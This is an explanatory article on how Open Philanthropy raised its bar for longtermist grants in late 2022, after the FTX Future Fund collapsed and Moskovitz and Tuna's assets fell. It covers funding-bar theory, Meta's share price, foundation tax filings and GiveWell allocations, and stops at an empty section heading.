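# How Open Philanthropy raised its bar for longtermist grants in late 2022

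## The two funders and what a funding bar is

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is an American organisation that advises donors, mainly the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, on which grants to make. It is one of the largest funders of AI safety, the field that tries to prevent disasters from advanced AI systems. In the last weeks of 2022 it raised the standard for grants in its longtermist programmes, which cover AI safety, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good. The FTX Future Fund, the other large funder of the same work, had ended that November when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, and the assets behind Open Philanthropy had lost almost half their value over the year. Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist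 commitments, ranked its past grants, and set a threshold that about 55% of its recent longtermist spending would have met.

### Who recommends and who pays

Open Philanthropy's staff look for projects, investigate them and recommend how much to grant. Most of the money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna, whose own philanthropy, Good Ventures, pays the grants. The arrangement goes back to 2011, when Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell set up a joint project called GiveWell Labs. The project became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, separated from GiveWell in 2017 and shortened its name to Open Philanthropy around the end of 2019. It was never wholly separate from its donors, since Tuna served as its president.

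A 2020 grant illustrates the two roles. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,593,333 for Ought, a research group working on ways to break hard questions into small pieces that people or machines can answer separately. A committee set the amount by pooling its members' judgments. Good Ventures lists the grant among its own in *Ought — General Support (2020)* and names Open Philanthropy as the recommender, but gives the amount as $1,333,333. Another donor may have paid the $260,000 difference, or Open Philanthropy may have revised its recommendation.

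Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* estimates the couple's giving at about $700 million a year by adding some $200 million from Good Ventures to $500 million from Open Philanthropy. That sum probably counts some of the money twice, since Good Ventures pays for what Open Philanthropy recommends.

### The longtermist portfolio

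Open Philanthropy had two chief executives in 2022. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder, ran the longtermist side. Alexander Berger ran Global Health and Wellbeing, which covered everything else, including grants to the charities GiveWell recommends, scientific research, farm animal welfare and several smaller causes. Both reported directly to the board. In *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO*, Karnofsky described Berger's June 2021 promotion as formally recognising a division of labour that already existed.

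Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of the present, since the people who may live later could vastly outnumber those alive now. Donors who hold it mostly try to prevent catastrophes from which humanity might never recover, such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over advanced AI. Open Philanthropy's longtermist portfolio, which it renamed Global Catastrophic Risks in 2023, had three programmes:

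- Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence. In 2021 its larger grants went to Redwood Research for work on AI alignment (making AI systems do what their users and designers intend) and to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for research on trends in AI and computing. It also continued to support two policy institutes, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Centre for the Governance of AI.
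- Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness. Grants in 2022 included research at Columbia University on far-UVC light, which could reduce the spread of airborne disease.
- Effective Altruism Community Growth. This programme paid for career advice, student groups, translations and videos, with the aim of bringing more people into work on the long-run future. Berger's side had a separate programme for effective altruists who focus on global health.

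Staff on Berger's side asked how much health or wellbeing a grant would add, in units such as years of life, while longtermist staff asked how much it raised the probability of a long-lasting and good future. Karnofsky conceded that the longtermist measure was very hard to check because, although staff could follow intermediate results, some of the premises behind a grant might not become clear for decades. Berger's team expected to recognise the effects of most of its work within about ten years.

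### The FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund was far younger, having launched in February 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, supplied most of its money, and three colleagues, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, also made major contributions. At launch it planned to give at least $100 million that year and thought it could in principle give up to $1 billion (FTX Future Fund 2022). Nick Beckstead, who had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, led the fund. The launch team of four also included William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher whose book *What We Owe The Future* brought longtermism to a wide readership that summer. The fund was interested in AI and biosecurity, but its interests were wider than Open Philanthropy's three programmes and included economic growth, relations between great powers and the quality of institutions.

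It also spread its decisions across many more people. Staff found some grants themselves and held one open call for applications. They also gave more than 100 outsiders, called regrantors, budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars to award as they saw fit. In its June update, the FTX Future Fund (2022) said it screened these awards for possible harms, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, usually within 72 hours. Staff thought they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, without deferring to the regrantor, which suggests they might have turned down the rest.

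Bankman-Fried had set up no endowment, so the fund could last only as long as FTX did. He told the *New York Times* in October 2022 that the giving was "more of a pay-as-we-go thing" because he was not liquid enough, a remark that Inside Philanthropy took up after the collapse. Beaty and Gamboa (2022), in *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried’s ‘effective altruism’ mindset for FTX troubles*, reported for the Associated Press that the fund's leaders resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before the bankruptcy filing, and warned grantees that it would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, had no money invested in FTX, and part of Moskovitz and Tuna's wealth was already in foundations.

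### The funding bar

A funding bar is the lowest value per dollar at which a funder will still make a grant. Suppose a funder has $10 million and receives twenty requests for $1 million each. It ranks the requests by the good it expects from each dollar and funds the top ten, so the tenth request sets the bar. If the budget falls to $6 million, the bar rises to the sixth request. The bar also rises if the budget stays at $10 million but ten more requests of similar quality arrive because another funder has closed. Then a third of applicants are funded instead of half, and some of those rejected are at least as good as applicants who were funded a year earlier.

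Real funders do not see all their requests at once, and a funder with a large fortune can save money for later years. So staff have to set the bar in advance by estimating what else the money could do.

Berger's side of Open Philanthropy had a reference point for that estimate. In *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities*, Berger (2021) named GiveWell's recommended charities as the standard for his whole portfolio. A grant for cleaner air in South Asia, for example, had to look at least as good per dollar as more money for malaria nets. Staff could adjust this bar quickly, and did so in mid-2022, when share prices fell. According to Berger (2023), in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, Open Philanthropy allocated $350 million to GiveWell's charities that year, down from a tentative plan of $500 million.

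The longtermist side had no equivalent. Karnofsky acknowledged in November 2022 that Open Philanthropy had never turned its longtermist bar into a precise formula. Grantmakers had general guidance on which sorts of request to fund generously, consider carefully or reject. To raise the bar, Open Philanthropy first had to find out where the cutoff had been in practice, then rewrite the guidance. Applicants had no figure to compare their projects with.

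One reason for the vagueness, I think, would be clear to any grantmaker with more money than projects.

Berger wrote that the size and number of good opportunities had historically been the main limit on longtermist spending. While that was true, staff seldom had to choose between two worthwhile projects, and the exact level of the bar mattered less. The fall in assets in 2022 made the trade-offs, in Berger's words, "much more direct".

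Other longtermist funders did use scores. In the Future Fund's open call, initial reviewers rated each of more than 1,700 applications out of ten. About 20% scored six or higher, the level that warranted fairly close consideration, and 18% of those received money. The fund accepted 69 applications overall, or 4%. The scores were personal judgments that ranked applications but did not estimate value per dollar. In June 2022, five months before the fund closed, its staff were planning a standard process for estimating cost-effectiveness.

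### How much each funder gave before the collapse

Open Philanthropy recommended more than $400 million in grants in 2021 and aimed to double that figure in 2022 and triple it by 2025, according to Karnofsky and Berger's *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*. It recommended over $650 million in 2022, the highest total in its history but short of its target for the year.

Most of this money went to Berger's side. Through 2022, Open Philanthropy had directed roughly 70% of its total funding to global health and wellbeing and 30% to longtermist areas. Applying the 30% share to single years gives about $120 million of longtermist grants in 2021 and $195 million in 2022, but these are rough estimates because the share is an average over all years. The 2022 figure may be too high. That year Berger's side allocated $350 million to GiveWell's charities and $150 million to the Regranting Challenge,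 a competition that funded strong programmes at other foundations. If the $650 million includes both in full, the three longtermist programmes had to share the remaining $150 million or so with farm animal welfare, scientific research and Berger's other causes.

Published figures for the Future Fund disagree, partly because they measure different things:

- By June 2022 the fund itself counted 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, with about $25 million more likely to follow soon.
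- By 1 September the total had reached $160 million, according to Fortune (2022).
- In October the trade outlet ChainCatcher gave $210 million, in ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022), by adding $50 million of regrants to the $160 million.
- In November Beaty and Gamboa reported $190 million, but for the FTX Foundation (the fund's parent) together with related nonprofits. Inside Philanthropy assigned over $190 million to the Future Fund alone.

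The ChainCatcher total probably counts the regrants twice. The fund's June total already included $31 million of regrants, and their growth to $50 million by September would fit within the overall rise from $132 million to $160 million. The Associated Press also describes the $190 million more carefully, so the best estimate for the Future Fund alone is about $160 million awarded by September 2022. The fund had paid out less than that. In October the FTX Foundation put its total giving at $140 million, including $90 million through the Future Fund, and many of the awards were paid in instalments over several years.

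Even at the lower figures, the new funder rivalled Open Philanthropy's longtermist side in size within months. Inside Philanthropy cited an expectation that it would provide up to 40% of all longtermist grants from effective altruist donors in 2022. By June it had made 76 AI safety grants worth about $20 million, compared with $30 million for biosecurity and $34 million for effective altruism. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that the AI safety total had reached about $32 million by August. The same overview cites an estimate by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that effective altruist donors spent about $40 million on AI safety worldwide in 2019.

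### Grantees that drew on both

Several AI safety groups had taken money from both funders. The Alignment Research Center, which studies how to align AI systems with human interests, received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation in 2022. Open Philanthropy had supported the centre that March, and in November it granted the centre $1.25 million over two years. The matching sums may be a coincidence. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), the centre announced that it would return the FTX money to the exchange's customers or creditors. It called the decision straightforward because it had spent little of the grant and other supporters were ready to replace the money.

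Ought relied first on Open Philanthropy and then on the Future Fund. According to *Ought — General Support (2020)*, Open Philanthropy recommended $525,000 for it in 2018 and $1 million over two years in 2019. A third Open Philanthropy grant followed in 2020. The Future Fund then gave Ought $5 million to build Elicit, a research assistant based on a language model. This was more than the three earlier grants combined, which came to about $3.1 million.

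The overlap varied across the Future Fund's grants. Staff-led grants made up $73 million of the first $132 million, and staff expected that other donors would have funded the best of them anyway. But staff believed they would not otherwise have known about most of the projects funded through regrants. Many regrants were small awards to students and individual researchers, and 110 of the 168 made by June were for less than $50,000. Open Philanthropy could expect to recognise many of the large organisations that lost FTX money, but to know much less about the individuals.

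Some of those individuals also received money from the Long-Term Future Fund, a separate grantmaker that specialises in small awards for AI safety and similar work. Open Philanthropy provided about 45% of its funding in 2022, according to EA Funds' *April 2023* (2023), and Beaty and Gamboa list the Long-Term Future Fund among the Future Fund's largest grantees. A researcher with a single grant from the Long-Term Future Fund could therefore be relying on both Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried without having applied to either.

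## Measuring the loss: Good Ventures' assets and Meta's share price

To reset its bar, a funder first needs to know how much money it has left. Open Philanthropy's staff tracked "available assets", meaning everything Moskovitz and Tuna expected to give through Open Philanthropy, whether it was already in a foundation or still belonged to them personally. The couple planned to give away virtually all of their wealth within their lifetimes, so the figure rose and fell with their total wealth.

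### The fall as Open Philanthropy reported it

Open Philanthropy published the changes in Good Ventures' assets as percentages, without a dollar total. On 5 July 2022, *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022* (Berger and Favaloro, 2022) reported that the assets had fallen about 40% since the end of 2021 and attributed the fall to the stock market. By the end of 2022 they had lost almost half their value, according to Berger's review of that year. The next figure came in March 2024, when *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) reported that the assets had regained about half of their losses and stood about 25% below their level at the end of 2021.

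Good Ventures' assets, indexed to 100 at the end of 2021, were worth about 60 in July 2022, a little over 50 at the end of that year and about 75 in March 2024. Most of the 2022 loss therefore came before July, at least four months before FTX failed.

The table sets these statements beside the closing price of Meta, Facebook's parent company.

| Date | Meta's closing price | Meta against end of 2021 | Available assets against end of 2021 |
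|---|---|---|---|
| 7 September 2021 (record close) | $382 | +14% | |
| 31 December 2021 | $336 | | |
| 3 February 2022 | $238 | −29% | |
| 30 June 2022 | $161 | −52% | about −40% (5 July) |
| 27 October 2022 | $98 | −71% | |
| 3 November 2022 (low) | $89 | −74% | |
| 30 December 2022 | $120 | −64% | almost −50% |
| 28 March 2024 | $486 | +44% | about −25% (27 March) |

Much of the fall in Meta's share price happened on two days. On 3 February 2022 the shares lost 26%, after the company reported a dip in Facebook's daily users and forecast weak revenue. On 27 October they lost another 25%, as investors reacted to shrinking profits and heavy spending plans. They reached their low of $89 a week later, eight days before FTX filed for bankruptcy.

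The year-end figure for available assets probably overstates what was available when Karnofsky decided on the pause. Meta's shares rose by about a third between their low and the end of December. Open Philanthropy gave no percentage for early November, but if the assets followed Meta's share price even loosely, they were lower then than at year-end.

### Inside and outside the foundation

Good Ventures Foundation, the couple's main grantmaking foundation, must report its assets, income and grants each year in a public tax return, Form 990-PF. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* page, which collects these returns, lists total assets of $4.38 billion at the end of the foundation's financial year in June 2021 and $4.00 billion a year later, a drop of only 9%.

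More than half of that drop came from the foundation spending more than it received in gifts. It received $170 million in gifts during the year and recorded $406 million in expenses, mostly grants. The rest of the drop came from investments. Dividends, profitable sales and other income brought in about $457 million, but the foundation also recorded a loss of about $654 million directly on its balance sheet, probably on investments it still held. The net investment loss was about $198 million, or 5% of what the foundation had at the start of the year.

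That year includes the second half of 2021, when share prices were still rising, so it does not match the period behind the 40% figure. But this mismatch cannot fully explain the difference. To lose 40% in the first half of 2022 and end the year only 5% down, the foundation would have had to gain almost 60% in the previous six months. The heavy losses must have fallen on the assets Moskovitz and Tuna still owned personally.

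In June 2022 Good Ventures had $881 million in company shares, 22% of its assets. Even if all of them had been Meta shares, a 50% fall in Meta's share price would have cost the foundation about a tenth of its value. More than half of its assets were in private equity, hedge funds and similar investments.

A year later Moskovitz moved a large block of shares into the foundation. The details are in Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation*, which covers July 2022 to June 2023. On 15 June 2023 he gave publicly traded securities worth $1.907 billion. The foundation did not name the company, but two things point to Meta:

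- For tax purposes a foundation takes over the donor's original cost. It sold $2.01 billion of publicly traded securities that year, and their original cost was only $235 million. Someone had acquired them long before at a very low price, as a founder would.
- Asana, the other listed company that Moskovitz co-founded, was worth only about $5 billion in total at the time. A gift of $1.9 billion would have been more than a third of the company.

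The foundation evidently sold the shares within about two weeks and spread the money across other investments. On 30 June its two largest shareholdings were Microsoft ($281 million) and Nvidia ($278 million), and Meta was not among the several hundred companies listed.

The foundation's later tax returns list total assets of $5.86 billion in June 2023 and $7.94 billion in June 2024. Contributions made up $2.7 billion of the $3.9 billion increase over those two years, and Moskovitz gave almost all of the $1.9 billion contributed in the first. His gifts don't increase available assets, because that measure already counted the money when he owned it. Investment returns, which were about 8% in the year to June 2023 and 30% in the year to June 2024, are a better guide to the recovery, but they cover only the foundation's part of the fortune.

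### How much of the fall came from Meta

Karnofsky wrote in November 2022 that Meta stock was not as large a part of the couple's portfolio as some people seemed to assume. Berger's emphasis was slightly different in 2024, when he attributed "much — but by no means all" of the volatility to Meta's share price. Neither gave a percentage, but share prices allow a rough test of their statements.

Meta's share price fell 64% in 2022, while available assets fell a little under 50%, say 48%. If the other assets had kept their value, Meta would have had to make up three quarters of the total at the end of 2021 to cause a loss of that size. But the American stock market fell by about a fifth in 2022. If the couple's other investments fell by the same proportion, Meta made up a little under two thirds of the assets at the end of 2021.

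Moskovitz also had a large personal stake in Asana, the work-management software company where he was chief executive. Its shares fell from about $75 to about $14 over 2022, a drop of more than 80% and steeper than Meta's. The foundation held only $37.9 million of Asana shares in June 2023, less than 1% of its assets, so this loss, too, fell mainly on Moskovitz's personal wealth.

Suppose, for illustration, that Asana made up 15% of available assets at the end of 2021. It would then account for about 12 points of the 48-point fall. If the assets other than Asana and Meta lost a fifth of their value, Meta would have been only a little over 40% of the total and caused about 27 points of the fall, a bit more than half. This would fit what both men said, since Meta did the most damage, but other investments produced a large part of the loss and the Meta stake was well below what an outsider might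 guess from Moskovitz's history. A different guess about Asana would change the numbers, so they show only that the two statements are compatible.

The recovery is harder to reconcile with a large, unchanged Meta holding. Meta's share price quadrupled between the end of 2022 and late March 2024, passing its 2021 record. In the illustration above, the Meta shares remaining at the end of 2022 would have gained about 46 points by then, bringing available assets almost back to their starting level. But Berger reported that available assets were still down 25%.

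Moskovitz's share sales probably explain much of the difference. Berger wrote that Moskovitz had continued to diversify gradually out of Meta over this period, so he would have missed some of the rebound. Meta traded at around $280 when Moskovitz made his June 2023 gift and was about 70% higher nine months later, although some of the companies the foundation bought instead also did very well. Asana's shares had barely recovered and were still below $16 in March 2024. Open Philanthropy had also recommended more than $750 million of grants in 2023, which reduced the remaining assets.

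By diversifying, the couple missed part of the recovery but made the budget less dependent on one company's quarterly results. Berger expected Open Philanthropy to remain somewhat exposed to Meta, though less than before.

### Why public wealth estimates misled

Outsiders estimating how much Open Philanthropy could still spend mostly used the Forbes and Bloomberg billionaire lists. These lists estimate personal wealth, so they left out money that Moskovitz and Tuna had already given to a foundation, even though Open Philanthropy could still direct it to grantees.

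Karnofsky warned in November 2022 that public reports of the couple's net worth gave a "substantially understated picture" of the available resources, partly for this reason. On 20 November, Moskovitz wrote on Twitter that Bloomberg's estimate looked pretty close, except that it left out "3B or so" of foundation assets. The Forbes figure was about half of Bloomberg's, so it was much further off by his account.

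Even Moskovitz's correction may have been low. Good Ventures Foundation had $4.00 billion in June 2022 and reported average assets of nearly $4.5 billion over the following twelve months. He may have been rounding from memory.

As an invented example, suppose the couple's personal wealth falls from $20 billion to $9 billion while their foundation stays at $4 billion. Bloomberg would report $9 billion and Forbes $4.5 billion, but $13 billion would be available for grants, about three times the Forbes figure. The lists would also make the fall look steeper, because personal wealth drops by 55% and the total by only 46%.

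In November 2022, a grantee worried about its next renewal could easily have concluded that Open Philanthropy was in much worse trouble than it was. The percentages Berger published were a better guide because they covered money both inside and outside foundations. But without a dollar figure, an outsider could not check them or turn them into a budget.

### The cut to GiveWell's charities in July 2022

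The loss changed Open Philanthropy's spending well before FTX collapsed. Beasley (2022) reported in *3 ways evidence-minded donors can prioritize their giving*, for the development news outlet Devex, that in January 2022 Favaloro was still talking about giving GiveWell's recommended charities "numbers like 500 million" dollars a year. The tentative plan was to give $500 million in each of 2022 and 2023.

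Berger and Favaloro announced in July that the 2022 figure would be $350 million. This was still $50 million more than the year before, but the increase was only a quarter of what had been planned.

The cut was 30% of the planned amount, smaller than the 40% fall in assets. GiveWell had found more good projects than expected, which was a reason to cut less. Open Philanthropy had thought GiveWell would identify about $430 million of grants in 2022 that were at least eight times as cost-effective as giving cash to poor people. By July it expected at least $600 million. Berger and Favaloro used a model of spending over several decades to weigh these extra opportunities against the fall in assets. They also raised the bar for the rest of the global health and wellbeing portfolio.

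Open Philanthropy settled on a fixed sum in July instead of waiting to see what others gave. If it had promised to fill whatever gap remained, other donors would have had less reason to give, because each dollar they gave would have replaced one of Moskovitz's.

The effect on GiveWell was immediate. It had begun the year expecting to have money left over but now expected to run short (GiveWell, 2022). It projected total donations of $500 million to $600 million and as much as $750 million of possible grants that were at least six times as good as cash. It planned to raise its threshold from about six times as good as cash to ten times, and to pause investigations of projects clearly below the new threshold. A programme it judged seven or eight times as good as cash would have qualified for funding in January but probably not in July.

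Open Philanthropy was only part of the cause of GiveWell's shortfall, since GiveWell also expected less from other donors. Berger felt partly responsible because he thought that publicity about the $500 million, together with GiveWell's statement that it would carry unspent money into 2022, had led some donors to hold back. They had reasonably concluded that GiveWell did not need their money. To help fill the gap, he and his wife planned to recommend that GiveWell's choices receive half of the money in their donor-advised fund, an account that holds charitable donations until the donor proposes where to send them.

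The fund for malaria nets and water treatment was the first to be visibly cut because of the fall in Meta's share price and the wider market, though its charities had no connection with FTX or AI.

### Why the longtermist bar stayed where it was

The same fortune funded longtermist grants, so a 40% fall should have mattered for them too. But the July announcement covered only global health and wellbeing. Neither it nor Berger's later reviews explain why Open Philanthropy left the longtermist bar unchanged at that point, though they do describe conditions that made a change less pressing.

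Good projects had been scarcer than money on the longtermist side, so its spending could continue for a while with a smaller fortune. It even grew in 2022 because, Berger reported, the programmes had matured enough to absorb more. Berger and Favaloro also had a numerical bar they could adjust, while Karnofsky had only general guidance.

The Future Fund was also spending fast. Explaining why Open Philanthropy had helped to buy Wytham Abbey, a conference venue near Oxford, Berger later recalled that FTX's huge commitments had made resources appear more abundant and had lowered Open Philanthropy's own bar for some grants. He did not specify when the bar fell or how widely the change applied. His account does suggest that FTX's money was pushing the longtermist bar down while Meta's falling share price gave Open Philanthropy reason to raise it.

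Individual grantmakers may have quietly become stricter over the summer, but longtermist spending still grew that year. In the autumn Open Philanthropy decided to reconsider how it divided money between its two portfolios, and Berger later gave both the decline in assets and FTX's collapse as reasons. Karnofsky said yes when asked in November whether the decline in Meta's share price and the markets was also a reason to raise the longtermist bar, though most of that decline had happened by July.

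## Deciding which way the bar should move

Karnofsky announced on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, that Open Philanthropy would have to raise its longtermist bar, but he could not yet say by how much. Even the direction was debatable, because FTX's collapse had left good projects without money, and within a day readers were urging Open Philanthropy to spend more. Whether a funder in that position should become stricter or more generous depends on what else it could do with its money. Open Philanthropy had described a way to think about that question four months earlier, when it cut its planned grants to GiveWell's charities.

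### Ranking fifty years of grants

Berger and Favaloro described an ideal procedure. Staff would list every grant they could make over the next 50 years and rank the list by the good each grant would do per dollar. They would set money aside for the grants in that order until it ran out. The value per dollar of the last grant they could afford would be the bar. The 50-year horizon reflects Moskovitz and Tuna's wish to give their money away within their lifetimes.

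A future grant costs less in today's money because the money earns a return until it is spent. In a footnote, Open Philanthropy assumed a return of 7% a year, at which $1 million grows to about $2 million in ten years. A $2 million grant in 2032 would therefore rank equally with a $1 million grant in 2022 that did the same amount of good.

Nobody could write such a list, so staff simulated many possible futures. In some, the cheapest ways to help disappear as poverty and child mortality fall, or new funders pay for them first. In others, waiting is better because investments grow or research finds better ways to help. Staff concluded that for grants like GiveWell's, the best bar was one that led them to spend 8% to 10% of the relevant assets each year. If assets fall by 40%, the same percentage pays for fewer grants, so the bar has to rise until the grants above it fit the smaller budget.

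Open Philanthropy measured the global health bar in multiples of 1x, the good done by giving one dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. It assumed that a dollar is worth ten times as much to someone who earns a tenth as much. The July 2022 calculation put the bar at 1,100x to 1,200x.

Berger had applied the same reasoning in November 2021, when he announced a cut of about 20% in the bar for GiveWell's recommendations. His reasons included growth in Open Philanthropy's assets and in the amount he expected other donors to give to similar causes.

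### What happens when another funder disappears

A toy example shows how the bar moves when one funder leaves a field and the other then loses money. Suppose the field has ten opportunities that can each absorb $20 million. The best does 10 units of good per dollar, the next does 9, and so on down to 1. Two funders with $100 million each can pay for all ten, so the bar is 1 unit per dollar.

Now suppose one funder leaves. The other still has $100 million, which pays for only the five best opportunities, so the bar rises to 6. If that funder then loses half its money, the remaining $50 million pays for the best two opportunities and half of the third, and the bar rises to 8.

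The total good falls by a smaller proportion than the money. With $200 million the two funders produce 1,100 million units of good, with $100 million the remaining funder produces 800 million, and with $50 million it produces 460 million. Losing the first half of the money reduces the good by only 27%, because the weakest projects are cut first. The dollars that remain are more valuable, so each further dollar lost reduces the good by more.

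The example assumes that both funders want the same things, but the Future Fund's interests were wider than Open Philanthropy's. Karnofsky (2022), in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, said Open Philanthropy would consider the fund's former grantees if their work fell within its own focus areas. Grantees outside those areas did not add to the list of projects Open Philanthropy was choosing from, however good they were.

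### The logarithmic rule

How far the bar moves depends on how quickly the opportunities get worse, and a neat list from 10 down to 1 is only one possibility. Where it lacks clear data, Open Philanthropy assumes by default that the good done in a field grows with the logarithm of the money spent there. If F is the funding and k is a constant that reflects how promising the field is, the total good is

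V = k ln(F)

and the value of one more dollar is the derivative,

dV/dF = k/F.

Under the logarithmic rule, each doubling of funding adds the same amount of good, and the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to funding. The next dollar does about 1% more good if funding falls by 1%, and twice as much if funding halves. In the toy example, this rule would have raised the bar from 1 to 2 to 4 as the money shrank, instead of from 1 to 6 to 8.

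Berger applied the rule to the Future Fund in his March 2024 review. Before the fund collapsed, he wrote, Open Philanthropy had predicted "(very wrongly, in hindsight)" that it would eventually grant tens of billions of dollars to reduce catastrophic risks. The collapse more than halved the total funding that staff expected the field to receive, so they expected the next dollar to do more than twice as much good.

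If one donor's exit more than halved the total, staff must have expected the Future Fund to give more than all other donors combined. With invented figures of $30 billion from the fund and $20 billion from everyone else, the collapse would reduce the expected total from $50 billion to $20 billion and make the next dollar 2.5 times as valuable. The fall in Open Philanthropy's own assets would raise that multiple further.

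The answer depends heavily on that forecast. If staff had counted only the Future Fund's expected share of longtermist grants in 2022, which Inside Philanthropy put at up to 40%, losing the fund would have made the next dollar at most about 1.7 times as valuable. Open Philanthropy estimated that it would be more than twice as valuable because it was counting future grants that the fund never made.

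This also means that some of the rise corrected an earlier mistake. Berger conceded that the grant for Wytham Abbey would not have met the new bar but did not think this alone was a big problem. He argued that if a funder's past grants all still look good after its expected funding halves, it was not spending aggressively enough before.

The defence works only if the forecast was reasonable when staff made it. The Future Fund could last only as long as FTX did, so a careful forecast would have given real weight to the chance that FTX would fail. Berger doesn't say whether "tens of billions" was an average that already allowed for failure or a guess at what would happen if FTX kept growing. If it assumed growth, the longtermist bar was too low even before FTX collapsed.

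### Why GiveWell's grants took the larger cut

A higher bar affects some grants more than others. Open Philanthropy calls a type of grant elastic if its value per dollar falls only slowly as it gets more money. Berger and Favaloro compared two imaginary charities. One distributes bednets. Its first $10 million achieves 1,100x and its next $10 million 1,000x, because it can expand to a neighbouring area with only slightly less malaria. The other looks for new malaria treatments. Its first $10 million achieves 2,000x but its next $10 million only 500x, because there may not be enough specialised researchers to hire.

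If the bar is 950x, the funder gives $20 million for bednets and $10 million for research. If the bar rises to 1,050x, the second bednet grant no longer qualifies, so the bednet charity loses half its funding. The research charity loses nothing, because its first grant is far above both bars and its second was already far below them.

GiveWell's recommendations resemble the bednet charity in that their value per dollar falls slowly as funding grows. In a footnote to the July announcement, staff estimated that giving GiveWell's charities $100 million too much or too little would be only about as bad as wasting $5 million. They calculated this loss by multiplying the misallocated sum by half the gap between its value per dollar and the bar. That implies a gap of about 10%, so an extra $100 million changed the value of the last dollar only slightly.

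Berger and Oehlsen (2023) added in *Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations for the Next Few Years* that GiveWell had many donors besides Open Philanthropy. In April 2023, GiveWell's median projection was that these donors would give $421 million in 2024, up from about $117 million five years earlier. They would fund GiveWell's best finds in any case, so Open Philanthropy was left supporting the projects nearest the bar. In farm animal welfare, by contrast, some of the best projects would often have gone unfunded without Open Philanthropy.

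Berger made the same argument about the longtermist portfolio. He said some of its opportunities were very far above the bar and others very far below, so a change in the bar should affect longtermist spending less than global health spending. When assets fell, global health should therefore take the larger cut.

The numbers fit Berger's argument only loosely. Open Philanthropy's yearly support for GiveWell fell by 71%, from $350 million to $100 million, as the global health bar roughly doubled. About 45% of recent longtermist spending would have failed the new longtermist bar. That is a smaller loss, as Berger's argument implies, but if nearly half the money would have failed the new bar, most of the grants cannot have been far above the old one. It is also unclear whether the two bars rose by similar amounts. When a reader asked Karnofsky in early 2023 whether the marginal longtermist grant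 was now two or three times as good as before, he had no good answer.

### The doubled global health bar

In October 2023 Berger and Oehlsen announced that the global health bar had risen to slightly over 2,000x. Open Philanthropy valued a year of healthy life at $100,000, so a grant now had to provide one for about $50, down from about $87 under the July 2022 bar.

They gave three reasons:

- Available assets were about a third lower than at the end of 2021.
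- Open Philanthropy had reconsidered how to divide its money, and global health would now get less than staff had expected. One of the causes was the growth in opportunities to reduce catastrophic risks.
- Newer programmes, such as those on air quality in South Asia and on foreign aid policy, had found many projects with high expected returns.

The fall in assets cannot explain much of the rise in the bar after July 2022. Berger and Favaloro had already allowed for a 40% fall when they put the bar at 1,100x to 1,200x, and by October 2023 the loss had shrunk to about a third. Berger and Oehlsen said the fall had made them more conservative, and the further losses in late 2022 may have made them warier of another drop. But most of the rise after July 2022 probably came from the new division of money and better competing projects.

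In the announcement, Open Philanthropy also set GiveWell's new allocation at $300 million over three years, or $100 million a year, which returned its support to the 2020 level. Total spending on global health and wellbeing would be at roughly its 2021 level over the next couple of years, so GiveWell's share would be much smaller.

Berger and Oehlsen expected GiveWell's marginal grant to be at least as good as in earlier years, and GiveWell said it had found more cost-effective projects than it expected to have the money to fund. But Open Philanthropy thought its own last dollar might now do up to 30% more good than GiveWell's, with a wide margin of error. It committed the $300 million anyway, partly because it wasn't sure the difference was real and partly because it felt obliged to give a long-standing partner time to adjust.

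GiveWell comes close to the ideal of one ranked list with a single cutoff. Open Philanthropy mostly gives each programme an annual budget and leaves much of the choice to the programme's staff. About three quarters of the money it expected to spend on its own global health and wellbeing programmes in 2024 came from budgets it had already promised, and Berger and Oehlsen expected some individual grants to still fall below the bar. The higher bar mattered most for decisions on starting new programmes. GiveWell's allocation was therefore the most elastic part of the budget and one of the few large sums that Open Philanthropy could still change.

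### A higher bar with the same spending

In global health, the bar went up and planned spending came down, as one would expect. More surprisingly, in *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”* (2023), Karnofsky announced a much higher bar for longtermist grants but expected longtermist spending to be "flat or up" in the coming years.

The toy example shows how both can be true. Suppose that, before the collapse, the surviving funder supported the opportunities worth 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and the other funder supported those worth 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. Once it is alone, the survivor spends the same $100 million on those worth 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6. Its weakest grant is now worth 6 instead of 2, and the projects worth 4 and 2 have lost their funding to better ones.

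When a funder raises its bar because it has less money, its spending falls, but spending can stay the same or grow if the reason is that there are more good projects to choose from. Berger made a similar point in 2021, arguing that if GiveWell found far more good projects than expected, the bar should probably rise, because Open Philanthropy's other programmes would probably be finding more too.

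Karnofsky's November 2022 post mentioned both causes, the Future Fund's grantees and growth in the longtermist community. That growth alone could have restored the old spending level fairly quickly. Berger estimated in 2024 that the set of projects above the new bar had been growing by around 50% a year, though its growth might have slowed by then. If 55% of earlier spending still qualified and that amount grew by 50% a year, it would pass the old total in about a year and a half.

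The new opportunities also changed how longtermist work compared with other uses of the money. If the next dollar spent on longtermist work did twice as much good as before, moving money there from other uses could do more good. Open Philanthropy reached this conclusion when it reviewed the two portfolios, so it kept the higher bar and still aimed to spend more.

### The case for spending more in the crisis

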